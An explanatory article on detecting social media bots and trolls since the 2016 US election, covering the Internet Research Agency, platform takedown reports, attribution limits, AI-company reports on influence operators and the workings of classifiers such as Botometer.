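# Detecting Trolls and Bots on Social Media since the 2016 US Election

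## Bots, trolls and coordinated networks, and what was found after 2016

Bot and troll detection is the attempt to find social media accounts that deceive other users about who or what is posting. Some are bots, which are automated accounts that pass for people, and others are trolls, which people run under invented names to sway a public debate. Platforms had fought spam and fake followers for years before the 2016 US presidential election. The field took its present shape afterwards, when Facebook, Twitter and American investigators found that staff of a St Petersburg company, the Internet Research Agency (IRA), had spent years posing online as Americans. Since then, platforms, academics and governments have tried to identify such accounts, count them and work out whether they change anyone's mind.

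A bot is an account whose posts are wholly or largely controlled by software. Many bots are harmless, and their owners openly identify them as bots. A troll, as the term is used here, is a person who runs accounts under a false identity to manipulate public debate, often for pay. In everyday use, the word also covers anyone who posts to provoke. The social media volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published in October 2019, starts with this broader sense and then narrows it to paid professionals.

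Many accounts fall between bots and trolls. On a part-automated account, a person writes some of the posts and software rewords, schedules or reposts the rest. The IRA had software like this. In *Prigozhin's propaganda team*, Poliakoff and Toepfl report that former employees described in-house programs that reworded Russian text, as well as bots for the messaging service Telegram and the Russian network VK. In a paid network, a business runs many accounts. In June 2019, Twitter attributed one such network to a commercial firm in Venezuela.

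### Four separate properties

A social media account can be automated, fake, coordinated or foreign without being any of the others, though press coverage often treats the four as one accusation. An account that publishes earthquake readings straight from a sensor, under the name of the institute that owns the sensor, is fully automated but deceives nobody. Vladimir Venkov, an IRA employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2018, allegedly posted by hand under several false American identities. Campaign volunteers who all post the same message on the same evening are coordinated, but they use their own names. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes the researcher Shannon McGregor, who calls this "a routine campaign practice". Fake accounts can also be domestic. Twitter suspended 130 that originated in Spain and pushed material about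 the Catalan referendum, and it tied them to Esquerra Republicana de Catalunya, a Catalan party.

A detector that measures automation will probably miss Venkov, and one that measures coordination will flag the volunteers.

### The Internet Research Agency

The most detailed public account of how the IRA worked is the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, an indictment that a federal grand jury returned in February 2018 against thirteen Russians and three companies. Its contents are allegations. According to the indictment, the agency registered as a company in July 2013 and moved into 55 Savushkina Street in St Petersburg around 2014. It employed hundreds of people and had departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman whose companies held Russian government contracts,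 funded it through a firm called Concord, which recorded the payments as software support and spread them over about fourteen bank accounts. By April 2014 the agency had a department focused on the American public, at times called the "translator project", which had more than eighty employees by July 2016.

"Specialists" created accounts that looked American and posted in day and night shifts to suit US time zones, using lists of US holidays. Some accounts used the stolen identities of real people. Staff tracked the size of real American political groups, how often they posted and how many comments each post drew. Two employees toured at least nine states in June 2014 to gather intelligence. According to the department's announcement, *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, the defendants allegedly hid where their traffic came from by buying space on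 servers inside the United States and connecting through those. After the election, they also staged two rallies in New York on the same day, one supporting the president-elect and one opposing him.

The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the IRA, at the Kremlin's direction, worked to help Donald Trump and harm Hillary Clinton, but that most of its content dealt with social divisions, above all race. Paid advertising was a small part of the IRA's output. The Committee counted about 3,400 Facebook and Instagram advertisements, compared with 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets.

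Those totals make the American operation look larger than it was, because much of the agency's work was aimed at Russians. Almond, Du and Vogel counted 2.9 million English tweets in the archive that Twitter later published (*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, 2022). The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that the agency had posted far more in Russian, especially during the fighting in Ukraine in late 2014 and early 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter shares millions of tweets linked to Russia and Iran* (2018). The Committee sets the IRA's $100,000 of advertising beside running costs of about $1.25 million a month, but the indictment attributes those running costs to "Project Lakhta", which targeted Russian and other foreign audiences as well as Americans.

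Poliakoff and Toepfl collected 350 CVs that former employees of the Internet Research Agency had posted on Russian job sites. The median age was 26, and only 14.3 percent reported advanced English. Hiring peaked in the first quarter of 2014, around the annexation of Crimea, and declined in the summer of 2016, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agency was built around the US election. People who advertise a job at a troll factory are not a random sample of its staff, but the CVs are useful evidence because they don't depend on any platform's judgement about which accounts were Russian.

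### How it came to light

Facebook made the first large disclosure in September 2017. Its chief security officer at the time reported about 470 inauthentic accounts and Pages that were connected with one another and probably run from Russia (Stamos, 2017). They had bought roughly 3,000 advertisements for about $100,000 between June 2015 and May 2017. Facebook also searched more widely for weak signs of a Russian origin, such as advertisements bought from a US internet address by an account with its language set to Russian. A Russian speaker living in the US could have bought such an advertisement, and Facebook did not attribute the 2,200 or so it found this way to any organised effort. According to the indictment, an IRA employee wrote that same month of "a slight crisis here at work" because the FBI had discovered their activity, and said that colleagues were covering their tracks.

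By its January 2018 update, Twitter (2018) had linked 3,841 accounts to the IRA. It reported separately on 50,258 apparently automated accounts that showed signs of a Russian link and had tweeted about the election. The IRA count could include accounts run by people as well as automated ones, and the automated accounts were not necessarily run by the IRA. In the period Twitter examined, the IRA accounts posted 175,993 tweets, about 8.4 percent of which concerned the election. Twitter also returned a few of the suspended accounts to "legitimate users", which shows that some had belonged to other people.

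The Senate Intelligence Committee had no detection system of its own. Facebook, Twitter and Google's parent company Alphabet handed over posts and account data, and outside analysts, including the cybersecurity firm New Knowledge (2019), examined them. The Committee acknowledged that it relied largely on the companies to identify Russian activity, and wrote that the full scope of that activity remained unknown to everyone, including the companies. The reports rely on the same identifications, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent reports would be.

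### The list of October 2018

In October 2018 Twitter publicly released an archive of the 3,841 IRA accounts and another 770 that it tentatively traced to Iran. The archive contained more than 10 million tweets and over 2 million images and videos, with the earliest posts dating from 2009. Researchers rarely get such a large set of trolls already labelled by someone with inside knowledge. Most later studies of the IRA on Twitter use this archive, and the makers of many detectors treat its labels as ground truth for training and testing.

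The archive covers only public tweets that the operators had not deleted, according to the download notes that beSpacific reprinted, and only specialists who signed an agreement could get a version without masked identifiers. Almond and colleagues point out that Twitter never disclosed why it suspected particular accounts or the dates it blocked them.

Twitter's dataset of IRA accounts also contained a substantial mistake. In February 2019 Twitter removed 228 accounts from it, leaving 3,613, after deciding that a different network, in Venezuela, had run them. Bloomberg News's *Twitter revises data on Russian trolls and 2017 activity* (2019) reports that the 228 accounts had created a false surge in IRA tweeting in mid-2017, larger than anything in the election year. Senators had displayed that surge at a hearing, and Bloomberg had based an article on it. The mix-up happened partly because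 both groups had used the same obscure broadband phone provider when they created accounts. The Committee's 2019 volume still reports a 52 percent rise in IRA activity on Twitter after election day, based on a July 2018 briefing that predated the correction. That figure is too high if the data behind it included the Venezuelan accounts.

Some independent evidence supports the list as a whole. Almond and colleagues reasoned that paid trolls would take public holidays off. They found that the accounts' English-language output was 35 percent lower on Russian holidays than on other days, after adjusting for weekday, season and US holidays. Americans have no reason to post less on Russia Day, so the drop is good evidence that a Russian workforce produced much of the archive, though it does not show that any particular account was run by Russians.

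### Conduct, content and a disputed term

Facebook removes accounts and Pages for what it calls "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (CIB), a term it introduced in July 2018, when Gleicher (2018), its head of cybersecurity policy, announced the removal of 32 Pages, profiles and Instagram accounts. Meta, the name of Facebook's parent company since 2021, describes CIB as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, relying centrally on fake accounts.

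Facebook applies its rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) based on how accounts behave, not what they post. Gleicher (2019) explains in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what these campaigns post is not provably false, and would be acceptable political speech if it came from genuine speakers. Fifty fake personas can therefore break the CIB rule by posting a true claim, but a real person who posts a false claim under their own name does not, though they may break another rule. Content is also poor evidence of who is posting. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Facebook's investigators had seen operators recycle real users' posts to build an audience, and that real users share memes without knowing that an operation made them.

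Under Gleicher's policy, an operator's identity has no bearing on whether a network breaks the rule, but it affects how much Facebook removes and how soon it announces the removal. Facebook reserves the heaviest measures for foreign operations and for governments that target their own citizens, even though the policy is supposed to disregard who the operators are.

Meta has also changed its definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB). An earlier version of its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy required that operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". The current version drops that condition, replaces "inauthentic accounts" with "false identities", and includes as a criterion whether operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or seem genuine. Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, conclude that Meta has narrowed the term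 over the years, so that activity it once removed as CIB can now stay up. A fall in removals could therefore reflect the changed rule as easily as a drop in coordinated activity. Removals are also hard to compare between companies because their definitions differ. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, report that Twitter's "information operations" had to have a reliable link to a state, whereas Reddit's "content manipulation" includes ordinary spam and vote-rigging.

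Critics of the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (CIB) object to both adjectives. In *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?*, douek (2020) argues that coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree" and that nearly everyone who posts is trying to game the algorithm a little, so deciding what counts as CIB involves a value judgement. In *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the term with "coordinated social media manipulation", which they define as the orchestrated use of several accounts to make content more visible and to deceive audiences. They argue that "inauthentic" confuses using a false identity with intending to manipulate. An invented name proves little on a site where everybody uses a pseudonym, and people can run manipulative campaigns under their real names.

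That seems right conceptually, but it makes detection harder. A platform can often establish that an account is fake, but its logs don't record intent. Thiele and colleagues propose inferring the sponsor from a campaign's scale, how elaborate its content is and how well it is disguised. Mannocci and colleagues avoid the problem by studying all kinds of coordination, including protest movements, and leaving the question of harm for later. CIB is still the accurate name for Meta's removals, because Meta used its own rule to choose which networks entered the record.

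### Who can see what

Platforms have non-public data about each account, including its device, login times and internet (IP) address. Vijaya Gadde, Twitter's legal and policy chief, said the company linked accounts through phone numbers, email addresses and sometimes IP addresses, according to *Twitter's Information Operations*. Outsiders can see the posts, their timing, the profile and the public connections between accounts.

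In 2019, Twitter argued that stated location, content, posting frequency and the accounts a user follows cannot establish a link to a state, and that searching for accounts that resemble known trolls also catches genuine people with unpopular views. The company had an interest in discouraging outside audits, and it had just drawn a wrong conclusion about Venezuela from its own private data. But it had a point about attribution. Patrick Warren, a Clemson University economist who studied the IRA archive, told Bloomberg News that coordinated activity is relatively easy to spot, but that tying it to a particular actor is hard even with all of Twitter's data.

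Researchers outside the platforms can also see less than they once could. In 2020 Twitter described itself as the only major service that offered public conversation data for study through an API, which lets researchers' programs collect posts in bulk. This access is largely why so much of the research concerns Twitter. In 2023 the company, by then under Elon Musk and soon to be renamed X, ended free access to the API. Laws that require platforms to share data with researchers have restored only part of what was lost.

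Anyone who builds a detector from such data has to report how often it is wrong, and four measures are common. Recall is the share of bots that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots. The false positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that the detector wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of bots among all accounts examined. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, because when bots are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most flagged accounts belong to real people.

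## Case reports from platforms and prosecutors

Most public knowledge about who runs fake accounts comes from case reports, in which a platform, a prosecutor or, more recently, an AI company describes a network it has investigated and usually shut down. Investigators with access to devices, logins and payments can sometimes name the person or firm behind an account, which is rarely possible from its posts alone. Some reports include much more of this evidence than others.

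### How an investigation runs

Many investigations start with a tip from outside the company. Meta's *October 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) covers 14 networks and gives the origin of each case. Two began with information from the FBI, and three with published reporting by the Washington Post, a Georgian election-monitoring group and local media in Myanmar. Public reporting also helped with two others. Facebook's own investigators found the remaining seven, in some cases because they were already watching a country before an election. Companies also tip each other off. In September 2020 Facebook found a network associated with the United Russia party after a tip from Twitter, according to Gleicher's *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*.

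Investigators then start from the few accounts they know about and look for others that share something strangers would be unlikely to share, such as a device, an internet address, a login pattern or an email domain. Payments are useful too, because somebody has to buy the advertisements, web domains and server space. A single shared trait can mislead, as it did when Twitter wrongly attributed Venezuelan accounts to the IRA.

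The next step is attribution, or judging who is behind the network. Locating the operators is easiest, identifying them is harder, and establishing who directs them is hardest. Drawing on years of analysing removed networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026) that technical signals might give Twitter confidence that a network operated from China without establishing who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it. Investigators may name only a country or countries. In 2022 Meta and Twitter removed accounts that had promoted pro-Western views in the Middle East and Central Asia. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Meta said the campaign originated in the United States and Twitter named the US and Britain as the presumptive countries of origin, but neither identified an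 operator.

The platform then removes the network. Under the policy Facebook described in 2020, it removed the accounts and Pages directly involved in a domestic campaign, including genuine ones. If a foreign actor or a government was behind the campaign, Facebook removed everything on the platform connected to the operation and to the people and organisations running it. It also kept looking for attempts by removed networks to return.

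After a takedown, the company may publish anything from a full set of posts to a sentence or two. Between 2019 and 2024, DiResta's group produced more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations, many of them based on data that platforms had shared. Google (2026), by contrast, described 1,763 YouTube channels only briefly in its quarterly bulletin, linking them to China and noting that they carried videos in Chinese and English about Chinese and US foreign affairs.

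### Rally Forge, October 2020

The Washington Post's reporting led Facebook to a network of 202 Facebook accounts, 54 Pages and 76 Instagram accounts. Facebook traced it to Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA and the Inclusive Conservation Group. Facebook removed the network and banned the firm.

People, not software, wrote the network's comments. The accounts used stock photographs and mostly posed as right-leaning Americans, although some had posed as left-leaning in 2018. They mostly commented under posts by news organisations and public figures, and rarely started conversations. Their comments praised Donald Trump, criticised Joe Biden or discussed trophy hunting. The network was active before the 2018 midterms, went largely quiet, and resumed in June 2020.

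Facebook's automated systems had already caught most of the fake accounts. Gleicher thinks this is why the operators switched to what he calls "thinly veiled personas", with names that were slight variations on their own. But Facebook began investigating only after the newspaper's report, so its software had apparently detected many of the fake accounts before anyone at the company connected them to a marketing firm.

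Facebook named the firm, Rally Forge, and its clients, published sample posts, and gave figures for followers (about 372,500 for the Pages) and advertising ($1.15 million). The advertising figure includes spending by genuine accounts that Facebook removed along with the fake ones. Facebook didn't publish the evidence that led it to Rally Forge, the number of comments, or anything to show whether the clients knew about the fake accounts. Readers can be fairly confident that Facebook had the right firm, since it was making a specific accusation against a named American business, but they can't check.

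### The 968 accounts of July 2024

The Justice Department (2024) published much more of its evidence in July 2024, when it announced the search of 968 X accounts and the seizure of two web domains. It alleged that the accounts belonged to a Russian bot farm that used software to create and run false personas. According to the department, a deputy editor-in-chief at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, led the software's development. The department also alleged that in early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a "private intelligence organization" with the Kremlin's approval and money, and that RT employees joined it.

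The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024) describes how Meliorator created fake personas. An operator chose a type of persona, and the program filled in the rest, including a location, political views and a life story. Some accounts had full profiles with AI-generated photographs and did most of the posting. Others were nearly blank and mainly liked existing posts. A third group, built from data collected online, looked the most genuine and amplified what other accounts had shared. The FBI and its partner agencies found the tool only on X, but its code referred to Facebook and Instagram.

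Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* describes how the FBI traced the accounts. The investigation began with a tip about two RT employees from another US government agency, which the FBI didn't name. The FBI obtained from X the email addresses behind suspect accounts and found that many used unfamiliar domains. An Arizona company had sold the domains to a customer who used a false identity and a connection routed through Lithuania. Records for a Google account associated with the domains included a Russian internet address. That account listed a recovery email address, which in turn listed another. This last address was created in December 2015, years before the bot farm existed, and was linked to a phone number belonging to one of the two RT employees.

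The phone number matches what the FBI had heard from a separate source, which is strong evidence about the employee. The evidence about the FSB and the Kremlin is weaker for an outside reader, because the emails lead only as far as RT and the account of who directed the project comes from the unnamed agency, whose sources remain secret. The FBI also wrote the affidavits to obtain warrants, so nobody had yet challenged them in court. When CyberScoop asked RT for comment, its deputy editor-in-chief, Anna Belkina, joked about tending the farm at her dacha.

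The FBI and its partners also published internet addresses, security certificates and mail servers associated with Meliorator, which other platforms could search for in their own records. They advised companies to vet the addresses before blocking them, and noted that two services on the list were legitimate businesses. They gave almost no measure of the bots' audience. One bot that shared a speech by Vladimir Putin had 23 followers, and the FBI gave no figures for the hundreds of others. X had independently suspended "a significant number" of the accounts before the government acted, according to the Justice Department.

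### X's two announcements in 2026

In late August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts". Of these, 200 were writing about AI and energy in the United States in ways that "could manipulate a legitimate debate", as quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (2026). Their posts blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills and strain on the grid, and some included AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. X published a few screenshots and said that it suspends accounts that break its Authenticity policy, but did not say how many of the 200,000 it had suspended.

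The 200 accounts are 0.1% of the total. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X gave no details of the operators, their ties to China, the reach of the posts or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. X's statement is compatible with the farm being a commercial spam business with one small political customer, but it could also be a state operation that had barely begun to use most of its accounts. The statement is not evidence that 200,000 accounts campaigned against data centres. This matters because some people later used the takedown against genuine critics.

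On 14 October, less than three weeks before the midterm elections, X announced that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts. It linked them to three suspected influence operations, from Iran, Russia and China, which had used fake accounts to target candidates and public figures "across the political spectrum". X said it had found them through "proactive sweeps and investigations", according to Dominican Republic Post's *X suspends 13,000 accounts, alleging foreign influence ahead of US midterms* (2026). Sunil (2026), in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*, notes that X did not say how many accounts it linked to each country and described its detection only as "a variety of detection methods". The announcement shows that X acted before the election, but offers no way to judge whether its attributions were right.

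Similar accounts were still on X two weeks later. On 30 October, Graphika, a New York firm that tracks online networks, reported activity there by Spamouflage, a long-running influence campaign that researchers link to China. One account seemed to replace another that had been removed, and four accounts with a history of Spamouflage activity were now promoting personas styled as Trump supporters. Graphika also flagged a supposed Philippine culture blog with more than 200,000 followers that was posting pro-China and divisive American material. It couldn't tell whether someone had hijacked the blog's account or bought it, which is hard to determine without X's login records. *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026) also quotes the Chinese embassy's denial that China interferes in US elections. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher quoted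 in the same piece, sees "no chance" that Spamouflage sways any real political conversation. He considers the network more effective at harassing members of the Chinese diaspora.

### Effort and effect in the 2022 midterms

Outsiders can say much more when a company hands over the posts themselves. On 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company gave a consortium of researchers data on six networks it had removed, all of which had tweeted about that year's midterms. Twitter had found technical links to China for three and to Iran for the other three.

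DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022) report in *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* that 592,333 of the networks' 705,864 tweets, or 84 percent, received no likes. The most successful tweet drew 31,303 likes, replies and other engagements. Real politicians, influencers and members of the public continued to dominate the conversations that these accounts tried to join.

The 84 percent figure is a good reason to be less alarmed by the number of accounts, but it combines data from very different networks. One pro-China network, which mostly posted about China and world affairs rather than the American election, supplied 1,872 of the 1,955 accounts and 44 percent of the tweets. Some of the tweets without likes may also have been retweets, since a like on a retweet normally goes to the original post. One account in another network produced more than 300 retweets a day.

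A few accounts did find an audience. A network of only 16 accounts, with technical signs pointing to both Iran and Israel, collected about 1.36 million likes. Its most popular persona, "AliciaSmith987", posed as a liberal American and had 24,319 followers. That persona's most-liked tweet, about Volodymyr Zelenskyy refusing asylum, received 29,120 likes. The network got into a community that was already sharing this kind of material by using "follow-back" hashtags, with which political activists promise to follow one another.

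Likes also don't measure some of what an operation achieves elsewhere. The account 10Votes81, from a network with links to Iran, posed as a progressive advocacy group and had just 2,244 followers on Twitter. But a candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook, and John Fetterman, then running for the Senate in Pennsylvania, replied to thank it for its support. On Reddit, an account that seems to have had the same owner apparently moderated a political forum. So the operation had persuaded some real people that it was a real organisation.

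DiResta sums up the lesson as "evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*". The number of accounts and posts measures effort. Likes and followers give some indication of reach, though they can come from other fake accounts. None of these counts shows whether anyone changed their mind or their vote, which requires comparing people who saw the posts with similar people who did not. The evidence also doesn't establish the claim by DiResta and colleagues that Twitter's diligence stopped the networks before they gained significant reach. They may be right, but several of the networks had been posting for months or years with little success, and might have kept failing if Twitter had left them alone.

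The analysts also acknowledged that they could not see Twitter's technical indicators, which a capable operator can falsify anyway. To attribute the accounts, they compared their behaviour with that of known operations. Sometimes they could also check against another platform. Three accounts posing as Floridians overlapped with a network that Facebook had removed, and one of them had shared a nearly identical post and image about Senator Marco Rubio about 19 hours before the Facebook Page did. This is good evidence that the two networks were connected, but not of who ran them.

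### What AI developers can see

Companies that make chatbots now also publish case reports. A social media platform sees an operation's posts when they appear, but may know little about how the operators produced them. If the operators used a chatbot, the company that makes it can see them asking for the posts, and sometimes drafting their plans and their reports to superiors.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a set of ChatGPT accounts labelled "Data Center Bandwagon". The users wrote in Simplified Chinese and asked for English comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity costs. Accounts posing as Americans then posted the results on X. The users also had ChatGPT edit work reports about how to build credible personas, keep backup accounts and avoid detection on Facebook. From these materials, OpenAI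 inferred that the users probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments, which X could hardly have learned from the posts. The cartoons and the subject closely resemble those in X's August announcement. The two companies may have been describing some of the same accounts, but X published too little to confirm this.

Most of the posts that OpenAI found received little or no engagement. The company placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how many platforms they use and whether they reach real audiences. OpenAI has an interest in the case because it depends on the data centres that the posts attacked. It published screenshots of the posts, but not the prompts or the work reports, so its identification of the contractor is as hard to check as a platform's attribution.

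A second OpenAI report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), shows how chatbot records can lead investigators to a larger operation. The company started from social media comments that users in Russia had told its chatbot to write without any sign that the writer was Russian. The comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel whose "sovereignty index" presented Russia favorably. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The institute rejected the charge that it was not a legitimate think tank, but Fortune (2026) found that one listed author had not known the site was using her name and that others had died before the institute was founded.

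Anyone can check whether articles were copied, so this part of the case is more convincing than an attribution based on private logs. The ChatGPT records were less useful for investigating the institute itself, because its articles had not come from OpenAI's models. A few real people in Israel seemed to have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia. Individual posts reached few people, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

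Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a similar report in September 2026, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covering misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report described nine influence cases from Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other regions, according to WDBO. Some groups had created hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people's and used them to amplify a single political view over a week. Anthropic believes it can detect operations earlier than the platforms can, because "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built".

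AI developers lose this advantage when operators use another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for video tools made by others. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) recounts that the same operation had come back after OpenAI exposed it a year earlier. Operators can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no developer sees the prompts. OpenAI reports that Chinese plans for "cyber special operations" emphasise locally run Chinese models. AI developers may therefore be catching the less careful operators.

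### Why takedowns are a poor count

Case reports can't be added up to estimate how common influence operations are. In October 2020 Facebook removed 7,947 Pages for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and 7,665 of them belonged to one network that Facebook linked to the youth wing of Azerbaijan's ruling party. If Facebook had found that network a month later, October's total would have been 96 percent lower, even with the same activity in Azerbaijan.

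The totals also depend on who investigates and what they choose to publish. DiResta calls X's August 2026 announcement the company's first public takedown in years, but the lack of earlier announcements doesn't show that influence operations had left the platform. Tips may also be scarcer now that the US government has dismantled some of the units that supplied them.

No one can calculate recall from these reports, because they don't include the networks that investigators missed. The false positive rate is just as hard for outsiders to estimate, because platforms seldom release the evidence for each removal or provide a way to examine accounts they wrongly included. Even so, researchers often use the accounts in takedown datasets as known examples when they build automatic detectors, which then learn to recognise the kinds of accounts that platforms have already caught.

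## Classifiers that score one account at a time

A bot classifier is a program that uses accounts already labelled "bot" or "human" to calculate how closely a new account resembles each group. Early detectors instead used hand-written rules. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) lists typical warning signs, including very frequent posting, repetitive text and following far more accounts than follow back. Operators could evade such rules by posting less often or varying their text, and the rules also flagged some real people. Researchers therefore turned to models that combine many weak signals.

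### From labelled accounts to a score

The best-documented example is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University built for Twitter. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) describes how it worked. The labelled accounts came from many sources. Human annotators had judged some by eye, others were fake followers bought from vendors, and a few thousand belonged to celebrities, who served as examples of human accounts. For each account it scored, Botometer collected the 200 most recent tweets, along with tweets that mentioned the account, and turned them into more than 1,000 numbers called features.

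Here are six such features for an invented account, "Dana":

| Kind of feature | Measurement | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Age of the account in days | 21 |
| Profile | Accounts followed, divided by followers | 20 |
| Timing | Posts per day | 40 |
| Timing | Variation in the gap between posts, in minutes | 3 |
| Text | Adjectives per post | 0.8 |
| Network | Share of retweets that come from a single account | 0.7 |

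A decision tree classifies an account by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its features. Suppose a program is building a tree from 1,000 labelled accounts, half of them bots. It tries many possible tests and measures how mixed the resulting groups are, often using Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of bots in a group. The impurity is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a group of only bots or only humans.

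Say 400 of the accounts post more than 50 times a day, and 360 of those are bots. Of the other 600 accounts, 140 are bots. The two groups have impurities of 0.18 and about 0.36, so the average, weighted by group size, falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. If no other question lowers the average further, the program puts this question at the top of the tree, then splits each group in the same way.

Dana posts 40 times a day, so Dana goes into the second group. The tree might next check whether the account follows more than ten times as many accounts as follow it, and whether it is less than 30 days old. Both are true, which puts Dana in a small group with 50 of the training accounts. Because 45 of those are bots, the tree classifies Dana as a bot. A real newcomer who had followed 1,800 people in three weeks would get the same result.

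A random forest makes such errors less likely by building many trees. Each tree is built from a random sample of the training accounts, and each split uses a feature from a random subset. Some trees will not use Dana's followers and will classify the account by its varied, chatty posts instead. If 64 out of 100 trees classify the account as a bot, Dana's score is 0.64.

Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score above which an account counts as a bot. A lower threshold catches more bots but also flags more people. Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018) compared Botometer scores with hand-coded labels for 206 accounts and found that a threshold of about 0.43 gave the highest accuracy. *On the Stability of BotHunter Scores* (Ng, Robertson and Carley, 2021) recommends 0.70 for BotHunter, a detector from Carnegie Mellon University. The two tools calculate their scores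 differently, so a threshold chosen for one can't be used for the other.

### Botometer

Botometer first appeared in May 2014 as BotOrNot. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) reported in *BotOrNot* that it received more than a million requests in about its first two years. By 2022, Botometer was handling about a quarter of a million requests a day. Many social scientists used it to study bots or to remove them from their data.

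Users often read Botometer's score as a probability, which Yang and colleagues warn against. An account with a score of 0.7 is more bot-like than one with 0.3, but its score doesn't mean it has a 70 percent chance of being a bot. To discourage this mistake, the Botometer website changed its scale to run from 0 to 5. It also added a Complete Automation Probability, which combines the score with an assumption about how common bots are on Twitter. In their example, a raw score of 0.96 corresponds to a probability of 90 percent, meaning that 90 percent of accounts with that score or higher are bots and 10 percent are people. Yang and colleagues call this 10 percent a false positive rate, but it is one minus precision, because it is a share of the flagged accounts and not of all humans.

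The fourth version of Botometer had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.99, which means that a bot picked at random from the test accounts would score higher than a randomly picked human about 99 times in 100. The developers measured this by cross-validation. They divided their labelled accounts into five parts, trained the model on four, tested it on the fifth and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The test accounts therefore came from the same collections as the training accounts.

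Classifiers performed much worse on unfamiliar datasets. In *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020) trained random forests on one dataset and tested them on another, and found that recall suffered most. The human accounts were fairly similar across datasets, but the bots differed more. The frequency of adjectives helped to identify spambots, while the ratio of accounts followed to followers helped to identify fake followers. A forest trained on spambots would probably give little weight to that ratio.

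Their solution, which became the fourth version, was to train a separate forest for each type of bot and keep one general forest to recognise humans. The highest score decides the result. Suppose the general forest gives Dana a bot score of 0.35, which counts as a score of 0.65 for "human". The spam forest gives 0.20 and the fake-follower forest gives 0.90. The fake-follower score is the highest, so the new version classifies Dana as a fake-follower bot, whereas the old version would have used only the general forest and classified Dana as human.

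Across six test datasets, average recall rose from 42 to 84 percent and average precision from 52 to 64 percent. Those averages probably overstate the new design's performance, because two of the datasets included bots that were also in its training data, and another contained only 27 bots. When Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues combined the test datasets and removed duplicates, recall rose from 77 to 86 percent, but precision stayed at 70 percent, meaning that three in ten flagged accounts were labeled human.

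Botometer's wording and sentiment features worked only for English, so it produced a second score without them for accounts in other languages.

Botometer depended on fresh data from Twitter, which it lost when the company closed free access in 2023. Its successor, Botometer X, provides stored scores. According to *Botometer X Python API*, a notice from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, these scores use data collected before June 2023 and come from BotometerLite, a simpler model that uses only profile information. Users can calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to the university's *Botometer Pro Api*. Without that data, they can't get a score for an account created since June 2023, and an account that has changed hands keeps its old score.

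### Judging an account by its neighbours

Botometer used some information about an account's connections, but graph neural networks rely on those connections much more. These models treat each account as a point in a graph and each follow as a link, and they use the features of linked accounts to help classify each one.

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *BotRGCN*, describe one of the simpler designs. The model first turns each account into a list of numbers, x, based on its profile settings, its activity counts, its description and its tweets. A language model called RoBERTa converts the text into numbers. The graph network then updates every account's list:

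new x = A·x + B·(average x of the accounts it follows) + C·(average x of its followers)

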